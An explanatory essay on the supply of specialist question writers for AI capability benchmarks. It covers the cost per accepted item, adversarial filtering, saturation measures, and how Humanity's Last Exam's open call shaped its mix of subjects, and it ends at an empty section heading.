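# The Supply of Specialist Question Writers and What AI Capability Tests Measure

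## What does a specialist question writer do, and why might there be too few of them?

A capability evaluation systematically tests what an AI model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. It usually relies on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks that every model under comparison attempts, plus a rule for scoring the results. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) also requires that a community of researchers adopt the dataset and metric as its shared way of comparing methods. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the tasks often stand in for real-world use.

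Many benchmarks run automatically, with software marking the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. But these benchmarks still depend on expertise, most of which the question writers supplied when they wrote the questions.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. Here is an invented one, from laboratory medicine:

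> A patient who feels well has a serum potassium of 6.9 mmol/L, a normal heart tracing and a platelet count of 1,400 × 10⁹ per litre. What single blood test would best show whether the potassium is truly high?

The benchmark's answer key lists "potassium measured in plasma" as the correct answer. Serum is the fluid left after blood clots, and platelets release potassium during clotting. A patient with far too many platelets can therefore have an alarmingly high potassium level in a serum sample but a normal level in the body. Plasma avoids this error because it comes from unclotted blood.

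This item is closed-ended, meaning it has one short answer that a program can mark. If the writer asked instead for a note to a doctor who is about to start emergency treatment, marking it would take a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The rubric would give one point each for explaining the false reading, requesting the plasma test, and advising the doctor to wait for the result.

### One item, from idea to audit

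The idea for a question comes from someone who knows a mistake that people in the field make, ideally because they have watched a colleague make it. For *FrontierScience*, a science benchmark from OpenAI, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads to write short-answer problems. Another 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote research problems from their own specialties. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on a language model from the Russian company Yandex, started from models' errors rather than specialists' knowledge. Yandex took anonymised questions from ordinary users, generated answers with several models, and had specialists in medicine and law look for errors, which became the raw material for items.

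Drafting a question is more exacting than it may seem. The *FrontierScience* writers had to supply every variable and unit needed for the answer, and a full worked solution. For *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of European business decisions, 47 screened practitioners wrote 413 open-ended questions, each with a marking checklist. Their instructions were to include plausible names, a specific place, at least one point of friction, and a stated goal with no hint of the steps towards it.

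Writing a benchmark takes more than knowledge of the field. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) lists four kinds of expertise it requires: knowing what counts as correct, encoding the test and its scoring, choosing a statistically representative sample, and packaging the test so that it runs reliably. Its example, a test of extracting medical terms from Mexican health records, needs a practising clinician, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a developer. Very few people are all four, but a team can share the work, and most large benchmarks have teams.

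Next, the writer or an engineer tests the draft on current AI models. The potassium item would almost certainly be rejected at this stage, because textbooks describe the effect and a leading model of 2026 would get it right. In *FrontierScience*, an olympiad question went back for changes when one of OpenAI's internal models answered it correctly. Keeping only the items that chosen models fail is called adversarial filtering. Our laboratory specialist would have to think of a case that her own hospital has seen but that isn't in the textbooks.

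An item that passes goes to a reviewer, a second specialist in the same field. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the reviewer answers without seeing the answer key. The reviewer of the potassium item might write "whole-blood potassium on a blood-gas machine". That is also right, because that sample has not clotted either, but a program comparing it with the key might well mark it wrong. A third specialist then settles the disagreement and corrects the wording or the key. Wang and colleagues instead asked the writer and reviewer to agree, and discarded the question if they could not. They required at least one independent review for a short-answer problem and at least two for a research problem, because research problems are marked with rubrics, which are less precise. A final panel of specialists read all the remaining questions.

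Somebody audits the benchmark after it is published, sometimes years later. An auditor could object that the potassium question omits the white-cell count, and that in some leukaemias the plasma reading is the misleading one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found documented quality issues in 40 of 60 benchmarks. These issues include wrong answers, ambiguous wording and contamination, which happens when benchmark questions turn up in a model's training data, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of benchmarks have wrong answer keys.

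### From exam papers to specialists

Early benchmarks needed few specialist question writers. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* traced the sources of several. HellaSwag (2019), which tests whether a model can pick the sensible next step in a sequence of events, took material from the how-to website WikiHow. For MMLU (2020), which has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, students collected free online questions, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote moral scenarios for the ETHICS dataset. Specialists had written some of this material for human candidates, and the benchmark builders got it for free.

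That stopped working when models passed the tests. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues turn this into a number. They take the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get *R*, and compute

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

so that *S* nears 1 as the leaders bunch together. By this index 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, at 0.7 or above.

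The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is fairly reliable, but the count of saturated benchmarks is less so, because it depends on how the formula treats test size. The formula treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth scores 90%, the index is about 0.95, which is "very high" saturation. With all 400 items counted at full weight, it falls to about 0.38, which is "moderate". When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band.

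Why should worn-out tests call for rarer people? Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give the argument in a compact model. An item's power to tell models apart is

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* the capability of the best models, and *z* the degree to which developers or models have already got used to the item. The function *φ* peaks at zero. An item is most useful when its difficulty sits right at the level of the best models, and useless when it is far too easy or far too hard. As *c* rises, the useful items get harder, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last because fewer people can write at that level.

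The first half of this is close to arithmetic, but the second half is an assumption, and it uses "hard" in two senses. A question can be hard for models without being at the edge of human knowledge. The medical and legal items for Alice AI came from ordinary people's queries, and spotting the errors took a competent specialist, though not necessarily a famous one. Still, as models improve, such errors should get rarer and take more expertise to notice. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) adds that crowdsourcing worked for ImageNet (labelled photographs) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), but breaks down where the expertise is rare and the answers are hard to check.

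November 2023 is a reasonable date for the shift to specialists. GPQA, released that month, is a set of multiple-choice science questions that PhD-level specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. GPT-4 scored 39% against 70% for human experts, and Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 reached 92% two years later. Humanity's Last Exam, which grew out of an open call in 2024 for questions that leading models failed, took this approach further. Rutgers, describing research by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, reports that the leading labs that train models have also moved from buying simple labelling to buying demonstrations of expert work in science, law and medicine.

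These are prominent examples, though, and nobody has good figures for the field as a whole. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 human annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 and noted how little evidence there is on the proportions of crowd workers and experts. Papers usually state the annotators' expertise (86.5% of tasks) but rarely their training (18.7%), and often leave out pay. It is also uncertain whether expert-written tests last longer. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones at comparable ages, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average. When the researchers modelled all the factors jointly, age and number of items had the most consistent effects.

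### Five meanings of "scarce"

People who build benchmarks complain of a shortage, but not always of the same one.

The starkest explanation for a shortage is that few people are qualified at all. Esposito and Zhang describe an "evaluative 1%" who combine deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, a feel for how AI models fail, and skill at designing tests. In their view, ten thousand lesser evaluators cannot replace a hundred of these people. The 1% is a framing from their earlier theoretical work, not a headcount. However, *Xpertbench* (2026) engaged more than 1,000 researchers, accountants, doctors and lawyers for a single benchmark. Perhaps many of them could not write the most demanding questions, but the pool is evidently not tiny.

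The supply also depends on who counts as qualified. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking the facts in AI-written research reports, required current PhD students. In pilot audits, professors had often been less attuned to fine detail.

Specialist question writers may just be expensive rather than scarce. Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is evidence that buyers pay more for difficult judgement, though the data mix training work with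 testing and come from a firm that sells such labour. It is also evidence that specialists are available to buyers who will pay a premium of up to 50%, and *DeepFact* paid its PhD students only about $30 an hour.

A qualified hospital specialist who is content with the rate may still have only two free evenings a month. *FrontierScience* research problems should take a scientist at least three to five hours to solve, so a reviewer who works through one properly spends half a day on it. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, points out that some academic fields already have too few people to referee their own journals and conferences. Refereeing and reviewing test questions draw on much the same people's spare time.

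Burnham says the worst bottleneck in his own work is a shortage of ideas. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematics problems that nobody has solved. Each must interest mathematicians and have a solution that a program can verify, and few problems meet both requirements. Paying a mathematician twice as much does not make her think of twice as many such problems. More mathematicians would presumably produce more problems, but at an unpredictable rate.

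Finally, there may be enough writers but too few reviewers. Burnham reviews all of those open problems himself and calls that a limiting factor. When each item needs a writer, a blind reviewer and sometimes a third specialist to settle disputes, recruiting only more writers mostly leaves more items waiting for review.

### What would show that writer supply limits measurement

Writer supply limits measurement if more writers, or better-paid ones, would change *which capabilities* benchmarks test, and not only how many questions exist. None of these shortages automatically distorts what people learn about AI models, so whether they do needs to be tested.

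If a team with a 400-item chemistry benchmark had twice as many writers, it might produce 800 chemistry items. That would be useful, since larger test sets separate the top models better, but the benchmark would still measure the same thing. Or the team might add a hundred items in laboratory medicine, which none of its benchmarks had covered. Only the second result supports the claim. Harder chemistry items fall in between, and count if they require something the old ones did not, such as planning an experiment instead of doing a calculation.

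A gap in what benchmarks cover doesn't by itself prove a shortage of question writers, because gaps have other causes too. The olympiad half of *FrontierScience* leans towards physics and chemistry because, according to Wang and colleagues, it is easier in those subjects to write questions that end in a number or an expression. Extra biologists would probably have changed little there. Changing the marking method did change the balance. The research half uses rubrics instead of short answers, and its 60 published problems divide equally among physics, chemistry and biology.

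In Esposito and Zhang's model, whoever pays for a benchmark captures only part of its value to society and therefore spends too little on it, however many specialists are willing to work. Better pay for writers would then widen what benchmarks cover, making the claim true as worded even though the shortage is of funding rather than people. The most informative cases are those where a builder raised the pay or widened the search for writers while keeping the answer format fixed, and we can see whether the mix of subjects changed.

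## How much expert labour does one hard question take?

A benchmark's builder chooses the specialists and pays for their time, including time spent on questions that are never used. When specialists only judge answers, the cost is low. The 484 participants in *ExpertQA* (2023) earned $15 an hour plus bonuses and spent about 14 minutes on each question-and-answer pair, or roughly $3.50 a pair. Questions that leading models fail cost far more, mainly because most drafts never make it into the benchmark.

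### The cost of an accepted item

Suppose a writer needs *h* hours for a draft and earns *w* an hour. Leading models then try the draft, and the builder keeps it only if they fail. Call the share of drafts that get through this check *p*. A reviewer who earns *v* an hour spends *r* hours on each surviving draft and approves a share *q* of them. To end up with one accepted item, the builder has to buy 1/(*pq*) drafts and 1/*q* reviews, so the average cost is

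$$C = \frac{hw}{pq} + \frac{rv}{q}$$

In an invented example, a draft takes three hours to write, a review takes one hour, everyone earns $100 an hour, and one draft in five passes each of two checks. The yield, meaning the share of drafts that end up in the benchmark, is then one in 25. For each question in the benchmark, the builder pays $7,500 for 25 drafts and $500 for five reviews, or $8,000 in total.

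Better models raise the cost by lowering *p*. In this table everything else stays as in the example:

| Share of drafts that models fail (*p*) | Writer hours per accepted item | Reviewer hours per accepted item | Cost per accepted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 5 | $3,000 |
| 20% | 75 | 5 | $8,000 |
| 5% | 300 | 5 | $30,500 |

The writers in the bottom row have more of their work discarded than those in the top row, but they are no slower or more expensive.

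GPQA gives a rough idea of how quickly *p* can fall. The share of its questions that OpenAI's models got wrong fell from 61% to 8% in two years. If a builder had kept commissioning questions of the same standard, with the other inputs unchanged, the cost of an accepted item would have risen from about $3,000 to $19,250. In practice, the writers would look for harder questions, which keeps *p* up but makes each draft take longer.

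The order of the checks also affects the cost. Running a model is cheap, so the builder does it before paying a reviewer. If the reviewer went first, she would have to read every draft, and the $8,000 item would cost $10,000, or $40,000 at a *p* of 5%.

The formula overstates the cost in one respect, because it treats a failed draft as a total loss when a writer can often add a complication and try again. But it also holds *q* steady while *p* falls, which understates the cost. However good a model is, it will "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, so as models improve, faulty questions make up more of what reaches the reviewer. If *q* in the bottom row of the table halved to 10%, the cost would double to $61,000.

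So a builder should also care more about how often a writer's drafts beat the models than about her hourly rate. A writer who succeeds half the time is worth $250 an hour if the alternative is one who charges $100 and succeeds one time in five. This may partly explain the premiums of 35 to 50% that Esposito and Zhang found for the hardest tasks and rarest credentials.

### Saving money on writers

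Du, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the expert labour needed for *SuperGPQA*, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in 285 subfields, from electrodynamics to dance studies. They had more than 80 experts, whom they defined as people who held a PhD or were working towards one. They hired undergraduates and master's students from leading Chinese universities to do the rest of the work.

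At first the students also chose the source material. The experts kept judging the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the project wasted "a significant portion of early funding" on them.

Suppose students cost $20 an hour instead of $100, but reviewers approve only one in twenty of their surviving drafts instead of one in five. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula again gives a cost of exactly $8,000 per accepted item. The builder saves no money, and each accepted item now takes 20 hours of the reviewer's time instead of five, even though reviewers are scarcer than students.

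Du and colleagues then divided the work differently, letting only experts pick sources, preferably worked examples from textbooks. The experts had to attach a screenshot of the original, which made later checking much faster. Students turned the material into multiple-choice questions, usually with nine or ten options, and checked wrong answers that language models had suggested. Software and models then screened the drafts. The experts re-solved only the questions flagged as suspicious, with full access to the web, and reported spending more than half an hour on each. Doing this for all 26,529 questions in the final benchmark would have taken over 13,000 hours, or about a month of full-time work for each of 80 experts.

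Some experts also wasted money by trusting solutions from exercise websites. Many of those solutions were wrong, and the project spent a lot of time and money correcting the answer keys. Several leading models gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning, probably because they had trained on those websites. Du and colleagues learned to be most suspicious of questions where the models all chose the same wrong option. A builder who keeps every question the models get "wrong" would keep these suspect questions too.

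An average cost for a whole benchmark can hide large differences between subjects. The project gathered a similar number of reference books for each subfield and supplemented them with existing datasets. Physical chemistry had 706 questions, while veterinary medicine and dance studies had 50 each, the project's minimum. According to Du and colleagues, more of the science and engineering questions met their standards for quality and difficulty.

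The benchmark labels 43% of its science questions hard, but only three of its 674 history questions. Yet the ten best models in each subject averaged 48% on history and 55% on science. Models can evidently still get a question wrong when it is easy for someone who knows the history, so writing the cleverest puzzle is not always the best way to get a high *p*. These scores are for models from early 2025, and the gap may well have changed since then.

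### How many writers a benchmark needs

If a builder limits how much each person may write, the supply of experts becomes a constraint as well as money. ByteDance allowed each expert to write at most three prompts for *Xpertbench*, so that the benchmark would not reflect the habits of a few prolific writers. Every expert also had to pass an exam in the field and complete a trial task before starting, so the cost of screening and training each person was spread over at most three drafts.

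At the invented yield of one in 25, a writer who submits three drafts contributes 0.12 accepted items on average, so a 400-item benchmark would need about 3,300 writers. If *p* fell to 5%, it would need over 13,000, and in many fields no rate of pay would produce that many qualified people. Dropping the cap would solve the problem but narrow the range of ideas.

ByteDance had a much better yield than this, since just over 1,000 experts produced 1,346 tasks. The acceptance rate is unclear, because *Xpertbench* puts the initial pool at only "over 1,000" prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a larger final set. But the marking method must have helped. The tasks are open-ended, most with 15 to 40 rubric checkpoints, and the best model scored 66%. A short-answer question that a model gets right is useless for separating the top models, but a task on which models earn between half and two-thirds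 of the marks still separates them, so the builder can keep it and *p* stays high.

Each task takes more labour. Each expert supplied the scenario, background material and a model answer. A language model drafted the rubric from these, and the expert or a colleague rewrote it and gave every checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10. Another specialist in the same field then reviewed it line by line and sent it back until they found nothing left to fix. Senior specialists spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

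### Repairing drafts instead of discarding them

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, gives the fullest published account of staffing. For this OpenAI life-science benchmark of June 2026, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, an average of a little over four each. All had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. OpenAI worked with them through a company called Tacit and paid them, but the paper doesn't give the rate.

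The rubrics alone contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. In one task, the model receives data on gene activity across a slice of cervical tumour and must sort the spots into four groups and recommend a targeted therapy. The model earns credit for finding that two of the groups are tumour, and for an odds ratio between 11 and 13 for one candidate target. To write those criteria, the scientist had to run the analysis herself. Such a draft probably takes more than three hours.

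But few of these drafts seem to have been discarded, because writers could revise a task as many times as needed. Accepted tasks went through an average of six automated review cycles, which the writers ran themselves, and at least two rounds of expert review. If a three-hour draft needs two rounds of expert review, each with an hour of reviewing and an hour of repairs, the item takes seven hours and costs $700 at $100 an hour.

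Revision fixes mistakes and vague wording much more reliably than it turns an easy idea into a hard question. Liu and colleagues don't describe any requirement that models fail a task, and at least three of the five models they tested passed 148 of the tasks at least half the time.

Their results also give a real estimate of *p*. All five models failed 171 of the 750 tasks on every attempt, so a builder who kept only those tasks would have kept 23%. Accepting any task that the best model passed less than a fifth of the time would have raised the total to 261, or 35%. The invented figure of 20% is therefore about right for experienced scientists writing against the models of mid-2026. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks. Stronger general models have come out since, so *p* is probably lower now.

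Reviewing took up a large part of the labour. Each accepted task needed either a verifiable answer or strong consensus, which OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) defines as at least 90% agreement among reviewers in the relevant field. With fewer than ten reviewers, all of them must agree to meet that threshold.

After that, OpenAI brought in 453 more specialists, who had not written any of the tasks, to judge the finished benchmark. They had 12 years' experience on average, and over 96% of them agreed that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. Their ratings are reassuring about the tasks' relevance, but they are weaker evidence that the rubrics are correct than independent attempts at the answers would be. Together, the writers and validators numbered at least 626, or about five specialists for every six tasks.

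### When nobody writes the draft

If a model writes the drafts, the larger term in the formula falls almost to zero. Dong, Ren and colleagues (2026), at the payments company Ant International, did this in *BENCHCOMPASS* for questions about payments, where the right answer can depend on the country, the card network and the stage of the transaction. Their system takes passages from official payment documents, matches them to one of 60 business scenarios, and has a language model write the question, answer and rubric. Automated checks remove questions that are ambiguous, that the source doesn't support, or that a person could answer without knowing anything about payments.

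Four payment practitioners made the final decisions on which cases to admit. They reviewed 30 cases together to agree on standards, divided the rest among themselves, and met again to settle the results. They admitted 306 cases. Using the hypothetical figures from earlier, the $8,000 cost would fall to the $500 for reviews, plus the cost of running the models.

That saving depends on the reviewers' time staying short. If any of three leading models got an open-book question wrong, two experts gave it an extra check, because the question itself might be faulty. The hardest questions, the ones a test builder most wants, therefore took the most specialist time. Each practitioner first reviewed a separate share of the cases, so Dong and colleagues can't say how often two practitioners would have disagreed.

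The questions in *BENCHCOMPASS* are also easier than those in LifeSciBench. Given the relevant rules, the best model scored 89.6% on the ordinary scenarios and 81.7% on a separate set with misleading or incomplete details. So the paper is better evidence that models can cut the cost of testing a specialised field than that they can write questions hard enough to test the limits of the best models.

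Its method also makes outdated questions easier to replace, an advantage the formula leaves out. Payment rules change often, so a question that a specialist wrote last year may now have the wrong answer key. When the documents change, the system can draft replacements, and the practitioners only have to review them.

### What more money can speed up

In mathematics, by contrast, some of the most specialised writers draft the questions. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, is a set of several hundred original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Leading models solved less than 2% of them at the time. Epoch AI later added a harder tier of research-level problems. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI holds some back for testing. Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, some weeks after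 the release. The arrangement covered the expense of the questions, but it also gave one of the companies being tested access that its competitors didn't have.

In an Epoch AI podcast, the host, Anson Ho, worried that if a benchmark takes six months to build, models may be able to solve it by the time it comes out. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, replied that it depends partly on which parts of the work can run in parallel. Writing mostly can, since 50 mathematicians can each write a problem in the time it takes one to do so. Greg Burnham's two bottlenecks in FrontierMath: Open Problems were ideas and his own review of every problem, which are harder to speed up.

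A single reviewer limits how fast a benchmark can be built. Suppose he has ten hours a week, takes an hour per problem and approves one in five. He then accepts two problems a week, so a 400-item benchmark takes almost four years, however many writers there are. At a *p* of 20%, 50 drafts a week fill his ten hours. At 5%, it takes 200 drafts, or 600 hours of writing a week. Better models therefore shift the bottleneck back towards the writers, unless faulty questions take up more and more of the reviewer's time.

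Coming up with ideas for a benchmark is harder to speed up with AI tools than building it. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that these tools double his own speed at building benchmarks, but added that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham was not impressed by the unsolved problems that models proposed. Adamczewski found that models lacked taste in picking programs for MirrorCode, his software benchmark, although their long lists of suggestions were useful and newer models were already doing better.

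Neither Adamczewski nor Burnham thinks that rising costs doom benchmarks. Ho asked whether anyone could keep spending millions of dollars on tests that approach saturation within a year or two. Adamczewski replied that it depends on whether the benefits are high enough. He argued that knowing what AI systems can do matters more as they do more, so the benefits may keep pace with the costs. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable. Burnham suggested comparing benchmark budgets with the revenue of AI companies.

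On that comparison, even the bottom row of the table looks affordable. At $30,500 each, 400 items cost $12.2 million, which is about 0.1% of a $10 billion annual budget, and Burnham puts the largest developers' budgets in the tens of billions. A university group could not afford that. The argument also depends on there being someone who values the answer and will pay for it, and Esposito and Zhang argued that the payer captures only part of the value. An AI developer that pays for the questions may also want to see them.

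Burnham also argued that a benchmark that is saturated on release still has some value, because it gives people measurements of what models can do instead of impressions. That is true, but such a benchmark can't distinguish the best models from one another, which is usually why it was funded.

He had a more practical answer to Ho's worry about time, which was to build smaller benchmarks faster and release a few of the harder questions early to see how models do on them. At $8,000 each, 20 trial questions cost $160,000. If the models solve them, the builder can drop the project and avoid spending $3 million on the other 380.

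## Who answers an open call for hard questions, and which subjects do they bring?

A benchmark builder who hires specialists has to decide in advance which fields to cover and whom to ask, but with an open call both depend largely on who responds. The best-known benchmark built from an open call is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions.

### What the organisers offered

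In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, asked the public for questions that leading AI models got wrong. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) gave writers until 1 November, a little over six weeks. The organisers wanted PhD students and above, or people with at least five years in a technical job at a company like SpaceX or Siemens. They had already tried questions from undergraduates, which tended to be too easy. As a rule of thumb, if a random undergraduate could understand a question, the models could probably answer it.

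Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes. The top 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, so half the money was for the top 50. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed earlier.

At most 550 questions could win money, so at least 78% of the 2,500 earned their writers only authorship. hynwprk, a top contributor to *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 14 accepted questions and $500 in total. The prize pool averages $200 per question across all 2,500, compared with $8,000 in the invented example of commissioned questions, so authorship had to make up most of the difference.

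Authorship is a much stronger incentive for academics than for specialists such as farm vets or tax lawyers. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, an economist describes the project as a great chance "to get my name on an important paper". The prizes were a poor substitute for people with less use for authorship, since the pool averaged $38 a question across the roughly 13,000 that reached human reviewers. The rewards therefore favoured academics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, describes the contributors as mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

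### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Writers entered their questions on a website, which tested them on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question that passed one to three reviews and helped the writer improve it. The organisers and reviewers they had trained then chose which questions to include.

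| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | over 70,000 | – | – |
| Questions that stumped the models | about 13,000 | 19% | 19% |
| Candidates after the first round of review | about 6,000 | 46% | 9% |
| Current public set | 2,500 | 42% | 3.6% |

About a fifth of the attempts got past the models, and human reviewers and organisers kept about a fifth of those. Overall, about one attempt in 28 led to a question in the public set, close to the one in 25 in the invented example.

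However, someone who reworded a question nine times before the models failed it could have logged ten attempts for one idea. The share of ideas that succeeded was therefore higher than 3.6%, but estimating how much higher would require knowing how often people tried again.

The 2,500 figure also undercounts the questions the organisers accepted. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions in the first public release, and the organisers later removed those that were faulty or easy to look up. They also kept some accepted questions private to detect models that had memorised the public ones. Counting the original 3,000 raises the share of reviewed questions that were accepted from 19% to 23%, and including the private set would raise it further.

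After the first release, the organisers reopened the website to latecomers and received thousands more submissions, even though the deadline for the prize contest had passed. According to the *Nature* paper, the new questions were about as hard and as good as the old ones. The organisers reviewed every late submission by hand, so the extra writers mostly added to their workload.

### The mix of subjects

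Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. The first column of figures below gives each subject's share of the questions, from the *Nature* paper. The other columns are calculated from those shares, and the last gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 50% in the subject, treating the questions as a random sample of that subject.

| Subject | Share | Approximate number of questions | Margin of error (percentage points) |
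|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 | ±3 |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 | ±6 |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 | ±6 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 | ±7 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 | ±7 |
| Other | 9% | 225 | ±7 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 | ±7 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 | ±10 |

The benchmark measures performance in mathematics fairly precisely, but a model that scores 50% in engineering could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Mathematics also carries the most weight in the overall score. A ten-point gain in mathematics raises the overall score by about four points, while the same gain in engineering raises it by only 0.4.

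A few prolific people strongly influenced the mix of subjects. Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* (2026) profiles Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist there who wrote 73 of the public questions, including more in mathematics and computer science than anyone else. He was the second most prolific contributor, so the top two together wrote at least 146 questions, more than the whole engineering category contains. Listing authors by their number of accepted questions encouraged people to contribute this many. A limit like ByteDance's three prompts per expert for *Xpertbench* would have prevented it.

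### Why so much mathematics?

The organisers write in the *Nature* paper that the benchmark emphasises world-class mathematics problems because these test reasoning that is useful across many academic fields. So they had little reason to reject good mathematics questions to balance the subjects.

The answer format also favoured mathematics. Every question needed either an exact answer or a list of at least five options. The reviewers' instructions, published with *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), ruled out proofs, requests to "explain why" and questions about ethics. Excluding proofs is a serious restriction for mathematicians, but they can still ask for the number that a theorem implies. A historian who wants to know why something happened has no obvious number to ask for.

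History can be made to fit the format, though. University of Arkansas' *History Graduate Student's Submission to 'Humanity's Last Exam' Among Top Contributions* describes a multiple-choice question by Earth Anderson, a PhD candidate, about the name "Auguste" in French royal tradition. According to Anderson, the models looked for the writer who first gave the name to King Philippe, but the question was about the origin of the name itself. Anderson took part because he was determined to have history represented. Subjects that depend on such determination will probably end up with fewer questions than subjects that fit the format naturally.

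Questions also had to be in clear English. Writers could ask about other languages, and one sample question is about syllables in Biblical Hebrew. But a specialist in Ottoman land records who works only in Turkish would have struggled to take part. The rule was less of an obstacle for mathematicians, because much of a mathematics question is notation.

Finally, people can only answer a call they hear about. Two AI organisations issued this one, and one mathematician who contributed saw it on Twitter. The call presumably spread fastest among people who already followed AI, many of whom work in mathematics or computing.

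It's hard to tell how much each of these mattered, because the published chart covers only the accepted questions. If mathematics also made up 41% of the 70,000 attempts, mathematicians turned up in greater numbers than other specialists, and recruiting more historians would have changed the mix. If it made up only 20%, mathematics questions must have passed the model tests and human review more often than questions in other subjects. In that case, many of the extra historians' questions would have been rejected.

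### How people looked for questions

The mathematician cesaregardito found the call on Twitter and got two questions into the benchmark. He describes writing them in a blog post, *Humanity's last exam*. He was attracted by the prizes and by his impression that the organisers cared more about the quality of questions than the quantity. He also liked that the website let him try a question on five models at once, some of which cost money elsewhere.

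He decided to ask only questions whose answer was a single whole number. He began with group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, at the level of a good undergraduate, and the models solved every question. He then tried master's-level questions that he thought might take a successful master's graduate a few hours. The weaker models usually failed these, but o1 solved most of them at the first attempt.

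When he ran out of ideas, he turned to the subject of his PhD, a specialised branch of algebra called modular representation theory. The models still got many answers right, but he now had some questions he could submit. He stresses that this material was less common than that of his master's courses, but not necessarily harder. Later he tried Galois theory, a well-known topic about the symmetries of equations. He had expected models to struggle with it, but none of those questions got through. His explanation is that the models had seen a lot of Galois theory in training and very little of the obscure calculations from his own field.

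Sometimes a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The question writer then changed the question so that the same guess would be wrong, but this worked only once. In three cases, a model found a better answer than the one he had in mind.

His account also shows why a mathematician with plenty of ideas may stop writing about what he knows best. He saw no point in submitting more than one question per topic, and he doubted that a benchmark covering all of mathematics would take more than one or two from modular representation theory. So he went back to old notebooks and textbooks on subjects he knew less well, where he had few topics he understood well enough to write about.

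The economist had similar trouble. Several models would often get a question wrong, but the last one would get it right. Even deliberately awkward tables of regression results (statistical estimates of how variables are related) were no longer very difficult for the models. The economist's son then suggested hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 4 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴, or 27,648, and the family found fairly small numbers that every model got wrong. The reviewers rejected the question as too simple. The economist did get a question accepted, having sent the reviewers a note explaining why it wasn't too simple.

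### What the rules kept out

The hyperfactorial question violated a ban on simple trick questions, plain calculations and anything an ordinary person could easily answer. The ban applied even to questions that every model got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam therefore doesn't test for many of the elementary mistakes that surprise people most about AI models, no matter how many writers know of examples.

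The organisers also prohibited open-ended questions, subjective interpretation and content related to weapons of mass destruction. For safety reasons, the call for questions excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics related to weapons, as well as cyberweapons and virology, so even a virologist who studied plant diseases would have had to write about something else.

The organisers chose to leave these gaps. Doubling the prizes might have attracted more virologists, but virology questions would still have been excluded. The ban on open-ended questions is a larger loss, because it rules out much of professionals' daily work, such as advising a client or planning an experiment. The *Nature* paper describes the benchmark as a test of structured academic problems, not open-ended research.

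### Who comes when the offer is different

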